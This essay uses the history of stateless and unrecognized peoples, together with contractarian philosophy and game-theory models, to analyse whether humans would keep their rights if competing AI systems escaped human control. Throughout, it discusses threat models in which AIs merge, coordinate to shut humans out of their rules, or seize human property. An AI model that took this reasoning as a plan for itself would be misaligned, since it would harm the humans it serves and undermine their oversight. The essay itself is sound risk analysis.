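# Humans as stateless people outside a society of AI powers

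## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence ask what would happen if AI systems surpassed people at nearly everything and stopped answering to them. Some expect a single system to end up in charge, while others expect many systems, built by rival companies and governments, with different goals and none strong enough to rule the rest. The second scenario has led to the hope that humans could be safe even if the systems are not kind, because rivals that cannot defeat one another need rules, and those rules might protect humans too.

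States have been in roughly that condition for centuries. They followed rules in dealing with each other, while many people lived within reach of their power without counting as members of their society. Some of those people had no state that would claim them. Others had their own rulers, laws and land, which the powerful states did not recognize. Their history is evidence about the hope, but only by analogy, and people who know the analogy well disagree about how far it applies.

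### The hope and its assumptions

The economist Robin Hanson stated the hope most clearly in his essay "Prefer Law to Values". *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the passage and disputes it. Hanson compares a future in which robots are vastly more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, but they can live among people whose tastes they find strange, so long as those people are law-abiding enough not to take their savings. If the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, humanity's "retirement income" buys a comfortable though not central place in a very rich world. On this view, people should work to preserve existing institutions such as property law in the age of AI.

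The reasoning starts from a balance of power in which no AI can dominate, because the others could combine against any that tried. Fighting between near equals would harm both sides, so the AIs agree on rules about who owns what and punish whoever breaks them. Humans already own property under law, so an AI that robbed humans would be a lawbreaker, and the other AIs would treat it as one. This last step is doubtful, because AIs may need peace among themselves without needing to extend it to humans.

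Even the earlier steps assume that there are several AIs of comparable power, that humans can't control them, and that they can enforce rules on one another. People dispute all three assumptions.

The assumption of comparable power has drawn the most argument. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways to end up with one AI instead of many. A breakthrough could give one system a head start that it uses to take control of the world. Several AIs could build a joint successor to represent their combined goals, or merge their minds to avoid the losses from competing. Yudkowsky and Soares call the outcome hard to predict, and they claim only that a plan that needs many AIs is off to a bad start. They count any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself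 as one AI, so a million copies of a program working to the same end would not make a society. A more ordinary version of the worry is that rival factions never form because the leading systems descend from the same model or had similar training, and so have much the same goals.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that even if AI progress is gradual, one project could gain a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. Many people expect gradual progress and therefore find a single dominant AI unrealistic. Kokotajlo drew the argument from historical cases and called it, at best, one argument among many. Economies of scale are another reason to expect concentration. In a company of human employees, coordination costs grow faster than the company does, which limits its size. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*,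 expected AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a person, to loosen that limit. Hanson finds it implausible that all such systems would merge to escape competition. A more moderate reply is that if AIs get better at coordinating gradually, power will also concentrate gradually, and people will have time to notice the harm and pull back.

Many researchers are trying to keep humans in control of AIs, which would make the comparison's assumption about control false. If people can still correct their AIs or switch them off, they own the AIs and do not need the protection of the AIs' rules. But according to *Strategic implications*, an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it seemingly cannot merge with one that does not, so the controllable systems may lose out to the others. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates control that exists only on paper by imagining a city whose laws give mice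 most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody can say when this arrangement will fail, but it is safe to predict that humans will eventually hold the power. The example is less persuasive about humans, who would start with much more than a legal title because they build the AIs and choose how to train them. How much this advantage helps depends on whether they use it before they lose it.

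Then there is enforcement. A worked example from the discussion under the LessWrong post shows why it matters so much. Suppose country A would beat country B in a war with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each side, and both know this. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, let A take over B on nine faces out of ten, and save $2 trillion between them. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will attack anyway whenever it loses the roll, and the probability that B falls becomes

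0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99.

B is better off fighting from the start. Two parties can see a bargain that suits both and still fail to reach it, because neither can make the other keep it.

AIs might be worse than people at making and keeping agreements. A human who breaks an agreement has a body, which makes it hard to hide from a government, while a program that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break its promises and escape. AIs may also differ from one another more than humans do, which would make it harder for them to predict one another. But they might be far better than people at keeping agreements if they can inspect one another's code and check promises directly. Even this would require some initial trust, because an AI can choose which code to show.

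At the far end of that ability lies merging. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much an agent wants them. If one AI has the function *U*₁ and another has *U*₂, they could both hand their resources to a successor that maximizes

*w* · *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) · *U*₂,

where the weight *w* reflects what each brought to the bargain. The successor has nobody left to keep the peace with, and *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* concludes that such AIs would have no reason to use laws at all, much less the same laws that protect humans. Human interests enter the formula only so far as *U*₁ or *U*₂ already contains them. The usual objection is that powerful AIs may not have utility functions that anyone can isolate and average, since whatever they want may lie scattered through a neural network. The defence is that designers will explore a very wide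 range of possible minds, that some of these will coordinate much better than humans can, and that competition will favour them.

So the hope depends on AIs being in a middle range, where they can hold one another to rules but aren't so good at it that they can do without rules. This isn't a silly thing to expect, since human states have spent a long time in that range.

### The prophet and the European powers

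The comparison with peoples outside the society of states comes from a short reader comment on the LessWrong post, also from 2019. In the comment's first example, a tiger kills a child and cannot understand why a whole band of hunter-gatherers then risks death to attack it, when the child is already dead. Hunter-gatherers who pillage a farming village are just as bewildered when soldiers on horseback arrive from places they never attacked. In both cases, the weaker side misjudges how well the stronger side can act together.

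The next case is the European colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and yet divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. The commenter imagines a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe who notices that the Europeans have laws to keep the peace among themselves and expects his people to benefit from them. He advises them to get themselves accepted as one more nation, make treaties and find allies, and trust that the balance among the Europeans will keep them safe too. The commenter says he would have been "disastrously wrong". Humans who trust in competition among AIs would be making the same mistake, because the AIs might fight furiously and still reach deals that cut humans out, as European powers often did to their native allies.

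This seriously weakens one version of the hope, that rivalry among the strong is enough to protect the weak. The strong can quarrel over who gets a territory while agreeing that its inhabitants have no say. But the prophet is invented, so his case doesn't show how actual peoples fared when they signed treaties or sought admission as states. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a longer piece on the conquests in the same history, warned that he was not a historian and had not studied his cases in detail. He thought they were suggestive but proved nothing about AI.

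Sceptics make a more basic objection. Europeans arrived in the Americas as strangers, whereas AIs start out inside human society, serving particular people and firms. Defenders of the comparison answer this too with a story, in which explorers discover an island called Atlantis in 1500. Its cliffs make invasion impossible, so Europeans enter only as slaves, servants and hired craftsmen, on terms the Atlanteans choose. Atlantean law forbids Atlanteans to learn foreign languages or understand foreign ideas, which represents humans' inability to keep up with AI research. By 1800 Europeans outnumber Atlanteans a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Few readers will think the Atlanteans are secure at that point, so the newcomers' start in service clearly guarantees the hosts little security. But the Europeans in the story bring their own loyalties from overseas, and it is an open question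 whether training by humans gives AIs different ones.

### Systems, societies and outsiders

"The rules the Europeans kept among themselves" needs a more exact definition, and the usual source is Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull distinguished a system of states from a society of states. States form a system when they have regular contact and interact enough that each must take the others' behaviour into account. They form a society, which Bull also called an international society, when they are conscious of certain common interests and values, consider themselves bound by common rules in dealing with one another, and share in the working of common institutions.

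A system includes whoever is strong enough to affect the others' plans. Membership starts to matter when there are rules, because rules create obligations to particular parties. If two states accept that neither may seize the other's land, a third party needs to know whether they accept that they owe it the same restraint. A people can trade and fight with a society of states for generations, and so belong to the system, without the states ever accepting that they owe it anything.

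The same distinction applies to AIs. Several AIs that only watched and deterred one another would form a system, and there could be a balance of power among them without any rules that protect humans. The hope requires a *society of AI powers*, meaning a group of powerful AI systems that follow common rules with one another. A *member* is a party that the others accept an obligation to treat according to those rules. An *outsider* is a party that is affected by what the members do but to whom they accept no such obligation. *Recognition* is the act by which existing members give an outsider rights under their rules. Humans might matter a great deal to the AIs' calculations early on, while humans still run the power stations, but never receive recognition.

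People have been outsiders in two quite different ways. One is to be stateless. Article 1 of the *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons* (1954), a treaty that the United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, publishes and promotes, defines a *stateless person* as someone whom no state considers its national under the operation of its law. Even a lifetime of residence in a country does not make someone its national if its law provides otherwise. The treaty does not apply to some people who meet the definition, including those who receive help from other United Nations agencies and those whom there is serious reason to suspect of war crimes. It promises the rest some protection. On property, for instance, states must treat stateless people at least as well as they treat foreigners generally. States made these promises to one another, and stateless people had no part in making them.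 In 2014 UNHCR still complained that too few states had joined the treaty.

An *unrecognized people* has its own political order, but states do not accept that it has rights under international law. It may have chiefs or kings, courts, and settled rules about land, and at home its members have everything a political order provides. They run into trouble when a foreign power arrives and treats that order as if it had no legal weight. Their problem is therefore different from that of a stateless person, who lacks a state.

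Humans outside a society of AI powers would at first resemble an unrecognized people. They would still have governments, courts and title deeds, but the AIs might not recognize these. If human governments later lost the power to protect anyone, individual humans would come to resemble stateless persons, because no institution acting for them would be one the AIs had to respond to. The table sets out the rest of the comparison.

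| | Society of states | Society of AI powers |
|---|---|---|
| Members | States that recognize one another | AI systems that accept that they owe one another common rules |
| Their rules | Treaties, diplomacy, respect for one another's territory | Agreements on who controls which resources, perhaps backed by inspection of one another's code |
| Outsiders | Stateless persons and unrecognized peoples | Humans, as individuals and through their governments |
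| What members take | Land, self-government, the protection of law | Land, energy, property, control over human affairs |
| Who could object | Other states, if they saw a reason to; the outsiders, without standing under the rules | Other AIs, if they saw a reason to; humans, with whatever leverage they still had |

Historically, exclusion took three main forms. Governments left people without any nationality, and Hannah Arendt argued that such people had lost the "right to have rights", the claim to belong to a community that will uphold their other rights. States acquired inhabited land by treating it as *terra nullius*, land that belonged to no one and that the first state to occupy it could keep. Nineteenth-century European powers applied a "standard of civilization" to decide which foreign governments could be full members of international society. According to *The "standard of civilization"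 as an English school concept* (2014), nobody ever codified this standard, and in practice it meant the forms of government then prevailing in Europe.

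## Why rules made for mutual advantage may leave out the weak

In 416 BC, Athens sent thirty-eight ships and over three thousand soldiers to Melos, a small island that colonists from Athens's rival Sparta had settled but that had tried to stay neutral. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to demand that Melos submit and pay tribute. Thucydides recounts the talks in the *Melian Dialogue*, though he probably composed much of it himself. The envoys refuse to argue about whether their demand is just. They say both sides know that "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel", and that where power is unequal the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it.

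Since the Melians could not appeal to right, they appealed to Athenian interests. They argued that if Athens destroyed a neutral city, every other neutral would expect the same treatment and become an enemy. This is an early version of the precedent argument, which holds that AIs would spare human property because each would fear being next. The envoys answered that the neutrals on the mainland felt safe and would be slow to arm, and that Athens worried more about islanders and its own restless subjects, who would see mercy to Melos as weakness. On this view, the precedent favoured conquest. The Melians also expected Sparta to rescue them, if only out of shame. The envoys replied that an ally first considers whether it has the stronger force. No rescue came, and when Melos surrendered that winter, the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children as slaves and sent five hundred colonists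 to live there.

Later philosophers took seriously the theory behind the envoys' remark. If rules of justice exist because they benefit the parties who keep them, the rules may leave out a party that can neither help nor hurt the others. The siege is only one case, so it can't show how outsiders usually fare among rival powers.

### Hume's weaker creatures

The philosopher David Hume claimed in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he meant mainly the rules that secure people's possessions and hold them to their promises. He tested the claim by imagining different circumstances. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would have invented property, just as nobody divides up the air. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, they would not need fences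 or contracts. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever keeps them alive, and a decent man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with anybody's sword. Ordinary life has property because it lies between these extremes. Hume thought the rules bind people only as long as they are useful.

He then supposed that humans lived among creatures that could reason but were too weak in body and mind to resist or make humans feel the effects of their resentment. Humanity would oblige people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain people, and the creatures could own nothing that people wanted for themselves. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote. Their ability to reason and feel resentment does not protect them, because they cannot retaliate. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*,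 describes the missing condition as a rough equality of power.

Pet cats are an example of gentle usage without justice. A 2022 post on the blog Bayesian Investor notes that cats have done remarkably well at getting humans to feed them, stroke them and pay for their medical care. Humans also cooperate to spay them, and cats have no say in it. Many people would be content with a cat's standard of living, but Hanson's retirees were supposed to have a right to their savings.

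Gentle usage may still be worth a good deal to the weak. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, argues that Hume did not regard duties of humanity as weaker or more optional than duties of justice. In Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, a rich man is morally obliged to share what he doesn't need with people in want, and a father to look after his children. Eighteenth-century British law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants from local property taxes. On Sugden's reading, the two kinds of duty differ in the feelings that produce them. Duties of humanity come directly from sympathy, while people feel bound by a rule of property only once they see the rule's value.

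Hume could take sympathy for granted because he was writing about people, but humans could not assume that AIs would have it. An AI with something like it might treat humans well however weak they became, but otherwise it would have no motive to treat them gently.

Hume applied the thought experiment to his own time. He wrote that animals are plainly in the position of the weaker creatures, and that the great superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and so to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the comparison false, since the peoples of the Americas could resist and sometimes did. But as Sugden notes, Hume says nothing more about the case, and it is hard to know how he would have shown that the Europeans' conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. The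 passage also shows a practical weakness in his test. The strong decide for themselves whether others are strong enough to count, and they have something to gain from deciding that they aren't, as happened many times in colonial history.

Hume describes one case in which a weaker group gains rights. He says that men acting together have the bodily force to hold women in a similar subjection, and in many nations they do, but women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society. He credits this to women's charm, which is condescending, but more generally, a group that would lose to a united opponent can win protection if some of its opponents take its side.

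Hume expected justice to spread. A family needs rules for itself, families that join together extend those rules to one another, and societies that trade do the same. The rules spread in proportion to "the force of their mutual connexions". Humans are well connected to AIs at the start, when humans supply the electricity and chips and are the customers. If those connections weakened, Hume's account suggests that justice would extend less far.

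### Who gets a place in the bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the most developed modern theory of this kind, tries to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, his argument starts from the fact that people can produce more together than apart, but each is tempted to cheat. They therefore do best by becoming people who keep agreements with others who do the same. Morality consists of whatever they would agree to in a fair bargain, where each person compares their own concessions with those of the others. Nobody may enter the bargain with gains made by leaving others worse off.

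A bargain made for mutual advantage includes only those whose inclusion benefits the others. Gauthier accepted the consequence that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". They are left out because nobody else would lose by excluding them. Their inability to sign an agreement is not the reason, since the agreement in modern theories of this type is purely hypothetical, as the philosopher Eggers explains.

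Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, distinguishes being unable to add to what the others produce from being unable to threaten or inconvenience them. Both are matters of degree. A party might do useful work and still take more from the others than that work gives them. So self-interested AIs could lose interest in a deal with humans who were still useful. On the other hand, Hanson hoped for less than most of this literature calls for. Eriksson is mainly concerned with people who need a share of what others produce, whereas humans with property would mostly need the AIs to leave it alone. That is easier to grant, but the AIs would still be giving up land and energy that they could use.

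Gauthier's ban on bringing ill-gotten gains into the bargain would do little to protect what humans own if AIs did not want their cooperation, because it constrains only those who want to cooperate with one another. Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who defends a similar theory, also argues in *Strategic Justice* that Gauthier had no right to begin with property in place. If all rules come from mutual advantage, then secure property is one of the things the parties gain by agreeing. Nobody can therefore assume that AIs would start their negotiations from humans' existing property rights.

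The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that, on theories like Gauthier's, justice stops applying where power is very unequal, which is where people normally think it matters most. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he proposed instead that just rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject when looking for terms that everyone could accept as an equal. By this test, weak people can reasonably reject a rule even if they have no power to change it.

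Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) argues that the contract tradition merges the question of who draws up the principles with the question of whom they are for. Only capable adults can negotiate the principles, but it doesn't follow that the principles should cover only them. She holds that human dignity entitles every person, whether or not they are useful to anyone, to a decent minimum of certain central capabilities, such as health and control over one's surroundings. She extends a version of this view to people in poor countries and to animals.

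Barry and Nussbaum are convincing about what justice is, at least to anyone who believes that robbing the helpless is unjust. But neither gives a purely self-interested party a reason not to rob them. However weak humans were, they would have a claim on AI powers that wanted to be able to justify themselves to everyone they affected. If the AIs wanted only to avoid losses, Barry's argument would show that they were behaving badly but give them no reason to change.

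### Repeated dealings with and without retaliation

Hume thought that rules of property could grow up gradually among self-interested people, without anyone issuing them. Sugden calls such a rule a Humean convention and sets out four conditions for it: everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, each person prefers to follow it as long as the others do, and everyone prefers having all follow it to having no rule. An understanding among AIs to leave one another's resources alone could meet all four conditions if "everyone" means every AI.

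Whether such rules leave out the weak depends mostly on the condition that each party prefers to follow the rule. A standard model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows what that preference depends on. Two parties meet repeatedly, and in each round each can leave the other's goods alone or take them. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one takes and the other holds back, the taker gets 5 and the victim 0. If both take, each gets 1. These payoffs, like the later figures for trade, are illustrative.

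In a single round, taking pays better whatever the other party does. Over many rounds the future counts too, and the discount factor, *d*, measures how much. With *d* = 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff now. Suppose that each party holds back until the other takes, and takes in every round after that. Holding back for ever is worth 3 / (1 − *d*). Taking now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when

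3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*),

which simplifies to

*d* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

With *d* = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and taking is worth 14. Equals who care enough about the future can therefore keep the peace even if they have no government and don't like each other.

Now suppose that one party can't retaliate, either by taking something back or by withholding what the other wants. The strong party then gets 5 in every round by taking and 3 by holding back, for totals of 5 / (1 − *d*) and 3 / (1 − *d*). Taking gives it more at every discount factor below 1. Patience supported restraint between equals, but here it increases the total that the strong party gives up by holding back, from 4 when *d* = 0.5 to 20 when *d* = 0.9.

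Most real cases lie between these two, and they show that the Athenian envoys overstated their point. Suppose the victim can answer a theft by reducing the taker's payoff to *x* in every later round. With *d* = 0.9, the strong party does better by holding back as long as *x* is below about 2.8. The victim can therefore deter theft without being an equal or being able to do much damage, as long as it can leave the taker somewhat worse off than the 3 that restraint would have brought. Hume's version of the condition, that the weak be able to make their resentment felt, is more accurate than a requirement of equality.

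The same reasoning limits attempts to study humans and AIs as if they were two countries that might go to war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a model in which each side avoids war because fighting destroys things that both want, and applies it only to AIs of roughly human power. Goldstein excludes much stronger systems because fighting destroys less as the gap in power grows, and he says that strategic models do not apply to humans who step on anthills.

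### Why the others would punish

If the victim can't punish a theft, somebody else might. Suppose that when one member of a society of AI powers takes from humans, the other members stop trading with it, and that this trade was worth *m* to it in each round. Taking gains it an extra 2 now and in every later round, and costs it *m* in every round after the first. It does better to hold back when

*d* × *m* ≥ 2.

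With *d* = 0.9 and *m* = 10, the left side is 9, well above 2, so it would be foolish to steal. The humans have done nothing to bring this about, and they could be as helpless as Hume's creatures and still be safe, which is what the hope about rival AIs requires.

When taking gains less, a smaller punishment is enough to deter it. If taking had brought an extra 0.1 in each round instead of 2, a loss of trade worth 0.12 would have deterred it. Deterrence therefore depends partly on how much the AIs would want what humans own, and whether they could easily get the same things elsewhere.

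But so far the model assumes that the others punish, much as the Melians assumed that Sparta would defend them. Cutting off trade hurts both sides, and a member that does not care about humans seems to have no reason to accept that harm. As Bayesian Investor puts it, a better balance of power among humans does not help chimpanzees much.

Members do have a reason to punish if failing to punish is itself an offence. Suppose there are six members, and trade between any two is worth 2 a round to each. A thief shunned by the other five loses 10, as before, and each of the five gives up 2 a round by shunning it. If one of them keeps trading with the thief, the remaining four shun that member too, and it loses 8 a round from the next round on. With *d* = 0.9 that loss counts as 7.2, which is more than the 2 it keeps by trading with the thief. So each member shuns the thief out of self-interest if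 it expects the others to do the same.

That proviso may not hold, because the members could just as well expect one another to punish only thefts from members and ignore thefts from humans. The table compares the two rules, assuming every member has some humans within reach.

| Whom the members shun | Payoff to each member per round when all follow the rule | Payoff to a member that departs from it alone |
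|---|---|---|
| Anyone who takes from members or from humans, and anyone who trades with such a taker | 3 + 10 = 13 | 15 in the first round and 5 in each later one, if it takes from humans |
| Only those who take from members, and those who trade with them | 5 + 10 = 15 | 13 if it spares humans; 3 if it also refuses to trade with members that take from them |

Both rules are stable because under either one, a member that acts differently on its own ends up worse off. With *d* = 0.9, a member that starts robbing humans under the inclusive rule gets a total worth 60 instead of 130. Under the other rule, a member that tries to defend humans loses most of its income and changes nothing. Members and humans have the same power in both cases.

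Vanderschraaf used a more careful model of this type to defend mutual advantage against the charge that it abandons the vulnerable. *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (Vanderschraaf 2011) had already questioned the assumption that only those who contribute may benefit. In the model, from *Strategic Justice*, a provider produces a good in each round and meets a recipient. An active recipient can refuse its share and destroy the whole good, but an inactive one can do nothing. Players give nothing to anyone who has cheated an innocent recipient, and they refuse that person's offers. With these penalties, equal sharing with everyone is stable. People who are sometimes inactive also do better under this rule than they would if everyone shared only with the active. Even a provider who meets only inactive recipients gains from the rule if it is itself inactive more than about 29 per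 cent of the time.

Eriksson accepts the result but doubts that it answers the charge. People who are sometimes inactive would do better still with a rule that covers everyone except those who are always inactive, since the same goods would then be divided among fewer people. It is usually easy to tell who is always inactive. She points out that the right penalties can make self-interested people do almost anything, so showing that penalties could uphold sharing doesn't explain why anyone would set up those penalties rather than others. The table has the same gap of 2 between its rules. AIs that expected to have weak periods might well want a rule that protects them during those periods, but they could limit its protection to AIs.

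This objection is serious if the members choose their rules together from scratch, but rules often come about in other ways. Sugden's example is the working-class communities in Britain that collected money for sick workmates before there was a welfare state. In his model, a worker who has paid when it was his turn is in good standing and receives help when he falls ill. If the group counts those who can never pay as always in good standing, the practice remains stable as long as there aren't too many of them. Sugden agrees with Eriksson that including them is not to the others' advantage. The group may include them anyway because people stretch a familiar rule, so that "everyone who is well should pay" becomes "everyone who is well should pay if they can", or because it finds turning them away inhumane. Once the wider rule is in force, people keep following it out of self-interest and come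 to resent anyone who breaks it.

A single member can also bring outsiders under the rules' protection by bargaining for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Andrew Cohen in which Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog. The dog offers Jane nothing, but she accepts the duties because she wants Bob's cooperation. One AI that cared about humans might do the same for them if the other AIs needed its cooperation enough. Critics reply that such protection is only as reliable as the sponsor's affection, and that sponsors may drop it when it conflicts with something they want more.

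People can also be excluded for reasons other than weakness. Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract* (1997) describes an agreement among white people, sometimes explicit but often only tacit, to keep power over everyone else, and Carole Pateman has written about a "settler contract" that served to take native peoples' land. These arrangements existed even though Gauthier's theory would count them as irrational, since the people they excluded could have cooperated to everyone's benefit. A society of AI powers might likewise exclude humans who were still worth dealing with, through prejudice or bad judgement, or because its members had come to expect it of one another.

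*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, a later article on Vanderschraaf's book, separates the claim that rules made for mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable from the claim that they only happen to. Vanderschraaf refuted the first claim with a working model in which such rules do protect the vulnerable. The second is harder to answer, because the same model also works when the vulnerable are left out. Members can therefore exclude the weak but don't have to, and whether they do depends on what leads them to one rule rather than the other.

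The rule already in force tends to persist because no member gains by abandoning it alone. If AIs took over a working legal system that protected human property, they would have to change it together before they could profit from dropping humans. Human governments find such joint changes slow and difficult. AIs that could inspect one another's code and make binding agreements might find them easy, and the extra 2 a round would then give them a reason to drop humans.

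## The right to have rights: how people without a state lose protection

Between the two world wars, European governments stopped protecting millions of people whom their own laws had covered. Each government used its power to decide who its nationals were, and because all of them already accepted that power, they did not need to reach an agreement. Unlike Hume's weaker creatures, who never had any standing with the humans around them, these people had held passports, owned property and gone to court like anyone else before they became outsiders.

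In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the best-known account of why rights that supposedly belonged to every human being turned out to protect only citizens. She had fled Germany in 1933 and was stateless for years before becoming an American citizen in the year the book came out.

### Rights with nobody to enforce them

The French revolutionaries declared in 1789 that all men had certain rights because they were human. No king or church had granted these rights, so none could take them away. But the revolutionaries also made the people sovereign, and the people lived in separate nations with separate governments. Political thinkers expected each nation to write these rights into its laws, and its citizens to change any laws that fell short. This left nobody responsible for a person without a nation. According to Arendt, nobody noticed the gap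 through the nineteenth century because everyone assumed that every human being was a citizen of some country.

After the Austro-Hungarian and Russian empires collapsed, the peace treaties that followed the First World War turned much of their territory into nation-states with very mixed populations. About 30 per cent of the roughly 100 million inhabitants became official minorities. The League of Nations, the international organization founded after the war, guaranteed their rights under the Minority Treaties. Arendt read these treaties as an open admission that a state would fully protect only people of its own nationality. The guarantee was weak because the League consisted of governments, which sympathized with the governments they were watching. Still, the minorities legally belonged to a state, and the statesmen who drafted the treaties never imagined that minorities might lose the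 right to live and work there.

### How governments made people stateless

The first laws for taking nationality away were narrow. In 1915 France passed a war measure against naturalized citizens of enemy origin who had kept their old nationality. Portugal went further in 1916 and denaturalized everyone born of a German father. In 1926 Italy made it possible to denaturalize anyone "unworthy" of citizenship, and in 1933 Germany gave itself the power to do the same to any national living abroad. The Soviet government had by then disowned about a million and a half Russians. Naturalized citizens usually lost their status first, and citizens by birth followed. Greece, which had taken in 45,000 Armenian refugees, had naturalized only 1,000 of them by 1928 and cancelled those naturalizations in 1936.

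None of this broke international law, which had long left nationality and expulsion to each government. Arendt thought governments had rarely used this power to the full because they felt some solidarity with one another and recognized common interests. When that restraint weakened, the law offered no protection. Humans could be in a similar position among AI powers. Even if the AIs never agreed to abandon humans, humans could lose their protection if the AIs' rules let each power decide who counted as its own and the powers began to use that freedom.

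Other governments now had people on their territory whom no country would claim. They could try to send these people home or naturalize them, but the home countries refused to take them back, and no European civil service could have handled naturalization on that scale, even if its government had wanted to. Since a government could not lawfully deport someone whom no other country would admit, the police smuggled people across the border, and the police on the other side smuggled them back. The refugees were repeatedly jailed for illegal entry. By the 1930s, Arendt wrote, an internment camp was the only "country" the world had to offer them.

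The League did give Russian and Armenian refugees travel papers, known as Nansen passports after its refugee commissioner. Governments did not want to extend the same privileges to Germans because they feared that even a little generosity would encourage other countries to expel unwanted people. This fear was partly reasonable, since a government that helped on its own took on the cost and might attract more expulsions. Similarly, if the members of a society of AI powers have agreed to ignore thefts from humans, a member that defends humans on its own loses its trade.

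### What they lost

Arendt describes three losses that stateless people suffered. The first was the loss of their homes. Refugees throughout history had lost theirs too, but stateless people could not find new ones. There was plenty of room, but organized states covered the whole earth, so being expelled from one came close to being expelled from all of them.

They also lost the protection of a government everywhere. A citizen normally keeps a legal status abroad because states have treaties about how to treat one another's nationals, but a stateless person has no state to make such treaties. During the Second World War, stateless people were worse off than enemy aliens, whose governments still protected them indirectly through international agreements.

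Arendt thought the deepest loss for stateless people was of a place where their opinions and actions made any difference. A refugee in a democratic country's internment camp could speak more freely than the citizen of a dictatorship, but nobody had to take any notice. A charity or a government agency might feed him, although no law required it to. Such help is close to what Hume called gentle usage. Arendt's "right to have rights" is the right to belong to a community where others judge people by what they do and think. Free speech and liberty are rights within such a community, so a convicted prisoner can lose his liberty and still belong to it.

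To tell whether someone has fallen outside the law altogether, she proposed asking whether committing a small burglary would improve his legal position. A stateless man with no right to live or work anywhere breaks the law just by being in a country, and the police can intern him without a trial. If he steals something, he gets a charge, a lawyer and a sentence of fixed length, and he can complain about his jailers. Her example from the United States is a Japanese American who was already in prison when the army ordered the wartime internment. He would not have had to sell his property at a low price, and he would have had a lawyer to look after it. A homeless citizen may also commit a crime to get a warm bed, but this doesn't improve his legal position, because he already had access to a court.

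Arendt argued that slaves, though unfree, had "a place in society" that stateless people lacked, because owners needed and exploited the slaves' labour. She condemned slavery for making people forget that human beings had taken the slaves' freedom away. But she thought an exploiter had a reason to keep the people he exploited, while nobody had a use for the stateless. That reason often protected slaves poorly, because where planters could cheaply buy more slaves, they worked the ones they had to death.

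According to Arendt, the Nazis took away the Jews' legal status, isolated them, and made sure no country would claim them before beginning to kill them. A German officer's March 1943 order on deportations from France required that Jews of foreign nationality lose their citizenship no later than the day of deportation. The officials evidently still thought that a tie to another state could cause trouble. But most of the Jews Germany murdered were citizens of Poland or the Soviet Union, and nobody had to cancel their citizenship first. Germany had conquered the places where they lived, and no authority that might have protected them had power there. Losing citizenship was therefore only one way to lose a state's protection.

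Arendt argued that being human was not enough to secure a person's rights. "The world found nothing sacred in the abstract nakedness of being human," she wrote. Refugees drew the same conclusion and demanded rights as Poles, Jews or Germans, because their nationality was the only thing about them that governments still recognized. No statesman took the societies for human rights seriously, and Arendt compared the language these groups used to that of societies for preventing cruelty to animals.

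### The Rohingya

The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, went through a similar sequence much later. Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law gave full citizenship to peoples such as the Burman, Karen and Shan, and to other ethnic groups that had settled in the country before 1823, but it let the government decide which groups qualified. The government left the Rohingya off its list of 135 recognized groups and has treated them as immigrants from Bengal, although many of their families had lived in Rakhine for generations.

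On paper, Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law preserved the citizenship of anyone who already had it, but officials did much of the damage afterwards. When they began replacing identity cards in 1989, they collected the old cards from many Rohingya and gave them no new ones. Many later received temporary white cards, which allowed them to vote in 2010. The government cancelled these cards in 2015, before the next election. By then, Rohingya in much of Rakhine needed permission to travel and to marry, and the authorities had confined over 100,000 of them to camps after communal violence in 2012.

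In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army burned villages and killed thousands of people, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Bangladesh let them in but regards them as nationals of Myanmar who must eventually go back, while Myanmar's officials have long called them Bengalis. The Rohingya are in the position Arendt described, in which each country says the other is responsible for them.

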